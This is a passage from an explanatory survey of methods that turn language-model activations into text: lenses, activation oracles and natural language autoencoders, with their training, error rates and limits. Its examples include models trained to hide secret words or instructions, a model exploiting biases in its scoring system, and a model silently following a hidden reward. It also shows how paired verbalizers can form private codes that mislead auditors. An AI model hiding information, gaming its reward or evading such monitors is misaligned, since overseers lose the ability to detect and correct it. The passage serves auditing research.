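The J++ lens also filters out spurious tokens and adopts a change from the forum post *R-lens*. When calculating the Jacobians, the R-lens treats normalisation factors and parts of the nonlinear functions as constants, much as RelP does for neuron circuits. This reduces the errors that build up as the calculation moves back through the layers. On the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens showed "basketball" at the token "Jordan" in layer 4, while the J-lens first showed it in layer 20. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that the J++ lens revealed intermediate steps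 more reliably than either of the other two lenses, though they describe this work as preliminary. These corrections may matter mainly in larger models, since the R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models tested and *J-Lens* reports a failed replication of the original method on GPT-2.

These lenses all name single tokens, so they cannot directly express a concept that takes several. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) suggests candidate phrases based on the source text and a likely first token, derives a direction for each phrase, and ranks the phrases by comparing their directions with the activation. This allows longer names, but the right phrase still has to be among the candidates.

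### Training data for questions about activations

A language model can write whole sentences about an activation if it receives the activation as part of its input. Training it to do this well requires examples with correct answers, but activations come without labels. *LatentQA* (2024) solves this by generating conversations for which the researchers already know an answer.

Each conversation includes an instruction that gives the assistant a personality or a constraint, such as talking like a pirate. The researchers run the target model on the conversation, record its activations, and pair them with questions and answers about the instruction. A question might be "What is the assistant's tone?" and its answer "Formal and professional". A second language model, the decoder, receives the activations and the question and learns to give that answer. In some examples, the activations come only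 from the user's message, so the decoder has to detect traces of an instruction that came earlier.

The decoder was better than competing probes at tasks such as uncovering hidden instructions. It can answer in full sentences, whereas a probe usually gives a number or a single token. But it learns only from properties that researchers can plant in a conversation and ask about, and it may not recognise other kinds of information.

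### Activation oracles

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more varied training would produce a general-purpose decoder. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of additional trained weights. Its prompt contains the activations' layer number, one placeholder token per activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

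The oracle processes this prompt normally through its first two layers. At each placeholder $i$, the researchers then add the activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own residual stream $h_i$:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The fraction keeps the direction of $v_i$ but gives it a length of one, and the factor in front rescales it to the length of $h_i$. If $h_i$ has length 50 and $v_i$ has length 200, the oracle receives $v_i$ at a quarter of its original size. Rescaling lets the oracle accept activations from different layers without further adjustment, but loses any information in their length. Karvonen and colleagues add the activation to $h_i$ because replacing $h_i$, as *LatentQA* had done, made the oracle's activations grow too large during training.

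The oracle trains on about a million examples of three kinds. The first kind is *LatentQA*'s questions about hidden instructions. The second turns seven existing classification tasks into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. In the third, the oracle receives the activations for up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens immediately before or after them. Examples of this third kind need no labels, so any collection of text can supply more. The training activations come from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model.

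The benchmarks were quite different from this training data. One used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT, each trained to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from these versions, and the word did not appear in the prompts. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On a second benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B followed encoded instructions that it was trained not to reveal, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, against 52%. Oracles matched or beat the best interpretability method on all four auditing tasks and the best method of any kind on three. One of the strongest methods that did not look inside the model was simply to have it continue a sentence beginning "The secret is".

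A further test used models trained on invented biographies. The oracle had to state facts about a person, such as their favourite food, from the activations for "My name is" followed by the person's name. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, up from about 5% without oracle training. It was 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These results show that an oracle can recover knowledge stored in a model's weights and absent from its input. But most of the answers were wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues note that the oracle often guesses because its training never taught it to express uncertainty.

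### The two halves of a natural language autoencoder

An NLA needs neither labelled answers nor a question. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the reasoning. Nobody can check a description of an activation directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. But if a second model can rebuild the activation from the description alone, the description must contain much of the same information.

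*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two modified copies of the target model. The first, the activation verbalizer (AV), receives a fixed prompt that contains a placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the placeholder's input vector. The verbalizer then writes a description, usually four or five short passages.

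The second copy, the activation reconstructor (AR), has only the target's layers up to layer $\ell$, where the activation came from. Its input is the description, placed inside another fixed prompt. A learned linear transformation plus a constant vector then converts the AR's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

With $h$ as the original activation and $z$ as the description, training minimises the average squared error:

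$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)} \big[ \lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2 \big]$$

Both vectors first get a length of one, so only their directions matter. If $\theta$ is the angle between them, the error is

$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2 = 2(1 - \cos\theta)$$

This is 0 for a perfect match, 2 for perpendicular vectors and 4 for opposite ones. To make the error easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, $\bar{h}$. This gives the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

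$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

For example, if guessing the average has an error of 0.50 and the NLA has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

### The warm start

Exact copies of the target model are a poor starting point, because the verbalizer has not been trained on an activation from layer $\ell$ in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They cut off texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the target's activation at the last token, and the reconstructor to predict the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

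Claude writes the summaries from the text alone, without access to the activations, so at this stage the verbalizer is learning to imitate Claude's guess about what the target is processing. The style of the summaries, with short paragraphs and topic headings, persists through the rest of training.

### One training step

After the warm start, the two halves train together without any summaries. Suppose the target model has just read a passage about officials arrested in Korea in 1519, which breaks off in the middle of a name: "in the Annals of the Jos". One training step then works as follows:

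1. Record the target's activation at "Jos", along with activations from other texts.
2. Sample several descriptions of each activation from the verbalizer.
3. Have the reconstructor turn every description into a vector, and measure its error.
4. Adjust the reconstructor so that each description leads to a vector slightly closer to the real activation.
5. Adjust the verbalizer to make descriptions with small errors more likely and those with large errors less likely.

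The table shows four possible descriptions with invented errors. Their average error is 0.40.

| Description | Error | Reward compared with the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Korean court chronicle; "Jos" begins the name of a dynasty | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| Formal account of court intrigue; a name has broken off | 0.28 | +0.12 |
| Chinese court chronicle; "Jos" begins an emperor's name | 0.32 | +0.08 |
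| Recipe; a list of ingredients comes next | 0.80 | −0.40 |

Step 4 trains the reconstructor by ordinary regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the real activation as the target. The verbalizer can't be trained this way, because gradient descent cannot pass the error back through the separate words it outputs. Step 5 therefore uses reinforcement learning, with the negative of the error as the reward. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each description with the others in its group. In the table's example, this update makes the first three descriptions more likely and the recipe less likely. The two updates happen in parallel, and the verbalizer's update holds the reconstructor fixed.

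In practice, the researchers apply a logarithm to the reward, which they introduced to limit the influence of a few very large errors. They also subtract a penalty when the verbalizer drifts from the way it wrote after the warm start. With $\beta$ as the strength of this penalty, the verbalizer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{AV} \,\Vert\, \mathrm{AV}_{\text{warm start}}\big)$$

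The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how much the verbalizer's probabilities for the next word have changed.

The FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps and reached 0.6 to 0.8 for the NLAs in the study. For Gemma-3-27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about 580 chip-hours, not counting the warm start. Karvonen and colleagues needed 90 hours on a newer chip to train an oracle for a model more than twice as large.

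### Why the text need not be readable or true

The objective compares two vectors and uses the description only as input to the reconstructor. The description could therefore be a meaningless code, as long as the verbalizer and reconstructor used it consistently. They could develop such a code together, because the reconstructor adapts to whatever the verbalizer writes. In the example above, step 4 trains the reconstructor to produce a vector closer to the Korean chronicle's activation even when the description is about a recipe. Some early runs without the warm start produced garbled text while their FVE rose. The warm start and the drift penalty, not the reconstruction error, keep the text readable.

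A readable description can also earn a reward when it is false. The third description in the table names the wrong country, but it scores above the group's average because describing a Korean court chronicle as Chinese still gives a fairly good clue to what it is.

The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this by warm-starting an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on false summaries written by Claude. After training, 99.3% of the NLA's claims about the text were wrong, but its FVE was 0.68, nearly the same as the 0.70 of an NLA with a normal warm start. The drift penalty does not prevent this, because it favours staying close to the initial summaries whether or not they are true.

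Training does remove text that carries no information. When the experimenters added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it could not help the reconstructor, and it took up space in a description limited to 150 tokens.

The false descriptions may have scored high because they still tended to quote the last token correctly. An NLA trained only on the part of each summary about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67, so for this model, describing the last token was enough to get nearly the whole score. The experiment used a small model and 20,000 documents, and the last token's share of the score may differ for larger models.

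Šekrst and Geld conclude that successfully reconstructing an activation from a text shows that the text identifies the activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly. A passport number similarly identifies a person without describing them.

There is also evidence that the descriptions are not an arbitrary code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, reordered their points and translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly, so the information is mostly in the meaning and not in the exact wording. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested the published NLAs for four models by adding and subtracting activations, as in "king" − "man" + "woman" ≈ "queen". When they used the activations at the words themselves, 80–87% of the descriptions named the expected word, and almost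 none mentioned the subtracted one. The verbalizers had never trained on combined activations, and an arbitrary code would probably not have handled them so well. But naming the right word is a simple case, and it doesn't show that longer claims about a model's plans or beliefs are true.

### What each method requires and can express

| Method | What people have to provide | What it can express | What it reads at once |
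|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 1,000 ordinary prompts | A ranking of single tokens | One token, at any layer |
| Activation oracle | Labelled training questions, then a question for each use | A free-text answer to that question | One or more tokens from one layer |
| Natural language autoencoder | Ordinary text, plus summaries by another model | A free-text description of a few hundred tokens | One token, at one fixed layer |

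Someone who already has a suspicion can ask an oracle about it directly, whereas an NLA's description may never mention the property they care about. But nobody can ask about a problem they haven't thought of. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and NLA descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question to an oracle would have revealed this. They also note that a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" contains a hint, so an oracle might guess yes without finding anything in the activation.

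The greater freedom also makes it harder to know where the words come from. A lens multiplies the activation by fixed matrices, so we can trace why a token ranked highly. Oracles and verbalizers are complete language models, so they can use what they learned in training about Korean history to elaborate on a weak signal in the activation. They also learn to recover information whether or not the target model uses it. The Jacobian lens does measure an effect on the target model's output, but it averages that effect across prompts and doesn't measure it for the prompt in question.

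The skills behind the two kinds of free text overlap. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retrained NLA verbalizers to answer questions, the verbalizers did better than a model with no earlier training on activations. But earlier training to reproduce the preceding text often worked about as well and took less compute, so an NLA isn't currently the most practical way to build an oracle.

### One layer and one token

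A published NLA works at a single layer, often about two thirds of the way through the model. In the example of Sonnet's silent arithmetic, the lens showed "nine" and "seven" at different layers. An NLA at one of those layers might describe only the intermediate result or only the answer.

The choice of layer can decide whether a reading succeeds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the scoring system. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned specific biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what they had in common. Activation oracles are more flexible because they are trained on activations from three depths, and a lens takes little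 enough compute to apply at every layer.

Whether a description includes the relevant information also depends on which token is chosen. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the NLA descriptions of the tokens right next to that statement did not mention the suspicion. Describing every token would help, but an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so this is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* reports that a length penalty made descriptions for Qwen3-8B about 40% shorter and lowered the FVE by only 0.015.

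Even with a description of the activation at every token and layer, a researcher would still have to work out how the activations are connected. Each description covers only what an activation contains, but the Dallas experiment required knowing that the model used "Texas" to reach "Austin".

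## Can descriptions written by a language model be trusted?

A description of an activation can contain claims about the text the model has read, such as "this is a Korean court chronicle", which anyone with the text can check. It can also contain claims about the model's own processing, such as "the model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'", which usually can't be checked against a known answer. Most of the evidence on natural language autoencoders (NLAs) concerns claims about the text, although auditors mainly need claims about processing.

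### Tests with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where the researchers could predict what an activation should contain. In one task, described in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), the target model read about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square always marked the right option or always marked a wrong one, and a grader had to tell which from the NLA's description. Scores on all five tasks rose during training, but some gains were small. On text classification, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%, so nearly all of its accuracy came from the warm start.

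Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model that only read the text would also do well on these tasks. Bazzani and Mossing therefore looked for facts that a model picks up but cannot easily state. They asked Qwen3-8B to name the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's writer. They tried 32 wordings of each question, and with almost all of them the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so a stronger reader could have found most of this information without looking inside the model.

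### How often the claims are false

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split an NLA's descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations into claims and check each one against the source text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly the same throughout training. The NLA got themes right more often than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, it identified the subject correctly but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

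Claims were also more likely to be true if they appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. The team therefore reads descriptions for themes and repeated points. This is sensible, but a verbalizer may also repeat a mistake, because neighbouring activations resemble each other.

Deleting true claims from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones did. Among the false claims, those related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. These differences held on average but were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

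Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in descriptions from the published NLAs for four open models. Yet a judge who saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and its description contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but the description correctly conveys that the text reveals someone's real name, and two of the invented surnames resemble the right one.

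Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs for three open models. An index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, so these correlations don't prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation. The rise differs from the flat rate in the Claude models, perhaps because the teams used different models and judges. Training for reconstruction didn't make false claims rarer in either study.

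### Private codes

Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely lowered the FVE, which is evidence against a private code between the verbalizer and its reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that this small loss did not grow during training. Removing contradictory statements or compressing the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but these rewrites also removed information, so the larger drop is not clear evidence of a code.

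A paraphrase test can miss a code that uses ordinary words with the wrong meaning. Suppose the verbalizer writes "Paris" whenever an activation encodes Rome, and the reconstructor has learned to map "Paris" to the activation for Rome. Paraphrasing or translating the description preserves the reference to Paris, so the FVE stays high.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes like this in small models trained on template stories, where the correct value of every blank was known. All five standard training runs produced false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. For the blanks with codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. The codes therefore worked only between the two models that had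 trained together.

Dingeto tested a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time, such as a name, in its descriptions. Of 1,517 claims, only about 2% noticeably worsened the reconstruction when changed. The real share is probably higher, because a control showed that the test often misses information that the activation contains. But masking all the content words ruined the reconstruction. The reconstruction score evidently depends on the general meaning of a description, and a single wrong detail barely affects it.

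### Steering with an edited description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether changing a description could change what the model does. They returned to the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", this time with Opus 4.6. At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor (AR). With $z$ as the original description and $z'$ as the edited one, they added the difference to the model's activation $h$ at the line break:

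$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z') - \mathrm{AR}(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

At strengths $\alpha$ of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the NLA was for the layer in which earlier work had located the plan. Some of the failures may therefore be due to choosing the wrong layer.

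This experiment doesn't prove that the model had a plan, because a vector built from text about mice might make the word "mouse" more likely even in a model without one. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took descriptions of the token at the end of the formula, changed "rewarded" to "penalized", and steered the model at that token with the resulting difference vector. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered it with a random vector.

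The edit changed only the description's statement about the reward, so it could not have worked by promoting a particular answer. This is good evidence that the NLA had picked up information that affected the model's choice. But the model's behaviour in this setting depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

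Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true of the model. Their argument has five steps:

1. A description is faithful if the role it assigns to an activation is the role that the activation plays in producing the output.
2. The reconstruction score measures only how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
3. To rebuild an activation, a text has to identify it, but it doesn't have to explain what the activation does.
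4. A false account of the activation's role can therefore score as well as a true one, if its wording leads to an equally close vector.
5. So a high score doesn't show that the description is faithful.

Šekrst and Geld use the example of an activation that occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". The table gives three descriptions of it. The errors are invented and equal, because Šekrst and Geld consider the extreme case in which these words alone are enough to rebuild the activation.

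| Description | Reconstruction error | Prediction if we suppress the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" | 0.20 | None |
| The same words; the model is deciding to soften bad news | 0.20 | Bad news becomes blunter |
| The same words; the model is estimating the reader's social class | 0.20 | Replies adapt less to the reader's apparent class |

The reconstruction score cannot distinguish these descriptions, though an intervention could. In practice, the added clauses would change the reconstruction slightly, and the score would depend on the direction of that change, regardless of whether the clause was true.

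The strongest reply is that an activation's role depends on its contents. If an activation leads the model to write "rabbit", it must contain information about rabbits that later layers can use, and a complete description would probably include that information. The steering experiments support this, because editing the words about a plan or a reward changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction.

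Šekrst and Geld accept these results but point out that the evidence came from steering the model and observing its output, not from the reconstruction score. They also question what the reward experiment shows, because the edited vector may have acted like a new instruction that penalises even numbers. The original activation could then have been a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, and all three would respond to steering in the same way.

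The argument is a convincing objection to using the score as proof. The experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports it, since an NLA whose statements were almost all implausible still reached nearly the normal FVE. But neither the argument nor two successful steering experiments can establish whether descriptions are usually right about a model's processing.

Šekrst and Geld propose a check that uses the existing reconstructor. An auditor edits the clause about the activation's role and compares the reconstructions made with and without the edit. If they are the same, the score is not evidence for the clause. If they differ, the auditor can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies. Šekrst and Geld also recommend reporting claims about an activation's role separately from words that only identify the activation.

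Bazzani and Mossing built one of the few tests in which the correct answer is about the model's processing. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to find out whether it had caused the error. A judge then had to determine from an NLA description whether the mark was the cause. Performance improved early in training and then stopped improving, and none of their changes to the NLA helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark. If so, no description of an activation could give the judge that information.

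### Rewarding more than one guess

Part of the problem may come from making the reconstructor commit to a single vector. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, so it is informative. But right and left cancel out, and no single guess does better than it would without the description. In general, if $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations compatible with a description $z$, the lowest possible expected error is

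$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

This is 2 with or without the word "horizontal", so training does not reward the verbalizer for writing it.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description. Its reconstructor receives the description along with a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise:

$$x_t = a_t h + b_t \varepsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$$

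Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ set how much of the activation remains. Suppose the activation points right, but the noisy copy lies midway between right and up. Without a description, the best guess is roughly halfway between the two, with a squared error of 0.5. The word "horizontal" rules out "up", and the error drops to almost zero. The verbalizer's reward combines these reductions in error over many noise levels.

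| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard NLA | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims without becoming much less informative, but most of its claims were still unsupported. It was also slightly worse at predicting how two of the three models would respond to a request. The new objective doesn't reward truth either. The example with four directions explains why descriptions might become more informative, but gives no reason to expect them to become more accurate.

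Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly by having Claude Opus 4.8 score each description against the source text and several possible continuations during the last 50 training steps. This substantially improved the accuracy of checkable claims. When they used a similar reward throughout training, the NLA's descriptions contained fewer errors because they became vague, with phrases such as "music listing involving release or artist context". Claude ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them, so this method doesn't directly reward accuracy in the claims that auditors most need.

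### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto takes a different approach and changes the model under study. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear predictors to the model during training. Each predictor has to recover chosen information from an activation, such as which of 64 words appeared recently. The model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}$$

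where the first term is the usual penalty for next-token predictions and $w$ sets the importance of the second. This gives the model a reason to keep the chosen information in a form that a simple probe can read.

In the template stories, new NLAs described the chosen content almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a real but small language model, 44% of the words the NLA reported were true, compared with 6% without RECAP, but the NLA still missed most of the words present. A separate probe was more reliable. Given one true and one false claim, it scored the true one higher 96% of the time, up from 82%. It remained accurate when an adversary replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high.

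Making 64 words readable raised the model's loss by about 0.01, which was within the noise, but making 512 words readable raised it by 0.14 to 0.20. Further training without the predictors erased the benefit within a few hundred steps. The benefit did not extend to other words, so RECAP can't help with a problem that nobody anticipated. RECAP shows only that the model stores the information. Altering the activation barely changed the model's behaviour, so Šekrst and Geld's objection still applies.

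### How confident an oracle should be

Activation oracles give no reliable sign of when they are guessing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared ways of estimating the oracles' confidence on the secret-word task from the previous section, using 20 secret words and 6,000 samples for each of four oracles.

The simplest way to measure the oracle's confidence is to ask it for a number from 0 to 100. Another is to ask the original question 20 times, with some randomness, and measure how often the most common answer appears. If the auditor knows the 20 possible words, the oracle can assign a probability to each. The last three columns of the table show the chance that a correct answer receives higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 50% is no better than chance.

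| Target model | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, choice of 20 words | Stated number | Agreement over 20 answers | Choice of 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 52% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 40% | 85% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 50% | 72% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 53% | 89% | 96% |

The confidence scores the oracles stated were not a useful guide to whether their answers were correct. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B was more confident when it was wrong. Having the oracle choose from a list of candidate answers worked best, partly because free answers were often generic words such as "secret" or "password". But an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no such list, so agreement between repeated answers is the most dependable of the methods tested for that task.

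### The wording of the question

Oracles are also sensitive to how a question is phrased. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model usually recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Jo took activations from 16 of these runs, including the tokens where the model gave its recommendation, and put three questions to the oracle:

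| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

On activations from unrelated prompts, the oracle chose "drive" in 19 of 23 clear answers, so only an answer of "walk" is informative. This makes 11 out of 16 stronger evidence than it would be if the oracle guessed evenly between the two options. The samples are small, but they show that a failed search is weak evidence unless the same wording has worked on a case with a known answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by about ten percentage points in either direction.

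An oracle can also answer correctly by reconstructing the nearby text, without using anything else in the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tests for this by taking activations from identical tokens that follow different earlier text and checking whether the oracle's answers differ in a meaningful way. An oracle that only recovers the tokens would give the same answer each time.

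### Concept-specific blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on activations from the model it will audit can make it less accurate. They prepared versions of Qwen3-8B for the secret-word task and then trained an oracle on each version. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a version with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a version with the same word.

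A probe could still find the secret word in the oracle's own activations, but the word became less and less likely as the later layers computed the answer. Removing the oracle's additional weights from layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" version tended to find "moon" but miss "leaf", and an oracle trained on "moon" tended to do the reverse.

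Bersia and Gaintseva studied five words in one model, and the effect was smaller in versions trained to refuse questions about the secret. The effect may not occur with every method that trains on the audited model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that one NLA started as a copy of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku and still revealed how that version exploited its scoring system. But the oracles with blind spots often gave the wrong word with high confidence, so asking the same question 20 times would probably not reveal the problem. Comparing several oracles with different training would be a better check.

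## How can the level of detail be set?

Most of the methods described so far have a setting that controls how much detail they keep. In a sparse autoencoder it is the size of the dictionary, in an attribution graph the pruning threshold, and in a natural language autoencoder the limit on the length of its text. Each setting trades the length of the description against its accuracy. We can choose a value in a principled way by measuring length and error in the same unit and minimizing their sum.

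### Counting the bits in a description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this idea to sparse autoencoders. Imagine sending an activation to a friend who already has the dictionary of features. The message has to name the active features and give the strength of each. With $k$ active features, a dictionary of $D$ entries and $B$ bits for each strength, its length is at most

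$$k\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active features for the same accuracy, but each name takes more bits.

A published autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, about 65 of which are active on each token. Describing a token's activation by listing the active features and their strengths, at 7 bits per strength, takes 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary of features could have one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that a single feature is always enough. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this, but they multiplied two terms that their formula adds, and the correct result is about 2,006. The autoencoder's description is the shortest with either figure, but it recovers only 93% of the variance, while the other two lose nothing.

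They also trained autoencoders of many sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared the ones that had equal reconstruction error. In small dictionaries with many active features, the features were fragments of digits. In very large dictionaries, they looked like whole digits from the dataset. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest messages, and its features were pen strokes that several digits share.

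### What a larger dictionary has to save

If we compare only dictionaries with equal error, we don't have to decide how heavily to penalize errors. To compare dictionaries with different errors, we can add to each description's length the number of bits the friend would need to correct the reconstruction.

If 20 features are active, naming them takes about 138 bits with a dictionary of 1,000 entries and about 338 bits with 1,000,000. (The formula above gives 199 and 399 because it also includes bits for the order of the features, which the friend doesn't need.) The strengths take the same number of bits in both cases, so the larger dictionary is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the error by more than 200 bits.

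How large an improvement is that? If the error resembles random noise spread evenly over the $n$ numbers of the activation, correcting it takes about

$$\frac{n}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

bits, where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error and $\delta^2$ is the squared error we are willing to accept. For the 3,584 numbers in the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, saving 200 bits requires cutting the squared error by about 7%. For GPT-2's 768 numbers, it requires a cut of about 30%. Real errors are not random noise, and some affect the model's output far more than others, so these figures are only a rough guide.

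The calculation also leaves out the length of the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore it because the sender transmits the dictionary once and then uses it for a very large number of activations. But a person who wants to read only twenty descriptions would spend more effort learning a million labels than the labels would save.

Counting bits can also determine when to split a feature. Suppose two concepts, A and B, are each present on 10% of tokens, independently. Recording whether each is present takes 0.94 bits per token on average. An autoencoder could instead have three features, for "A only", "B only" and "both". This lowers the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19, so a sparsity penalty favours it, but recording them takes 0.95 bits. If A and B instead occur together on 8% of tokens, the three features take only 0.69 bits, so splitting makes sense.

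A short message can still be unreadable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that a reader be able to understand each feature separately and then add up the meanings. Otherwise, the reader of a dictionary of 25,000 features might have to learn how each of about 312 million pairs interacts.

### Asking for more or less detail

A single best length suits a single reader. Bayani and Mitsch, in *Fanoos*, built a system that lets the reader change the level during a conversation. They tested it on a neural network that balances a two-part pole on a moving cart. The network has seven inputs, such as angles and speeds, and it outputs a torque and an estimate of how favourable the situation is. A user can ask, for instance, when it usually applies a low torque while rating the situation highly. The system then works as follows:

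1. It divides the space of possible inputs into boxes, each of which allows a range of values for every input.
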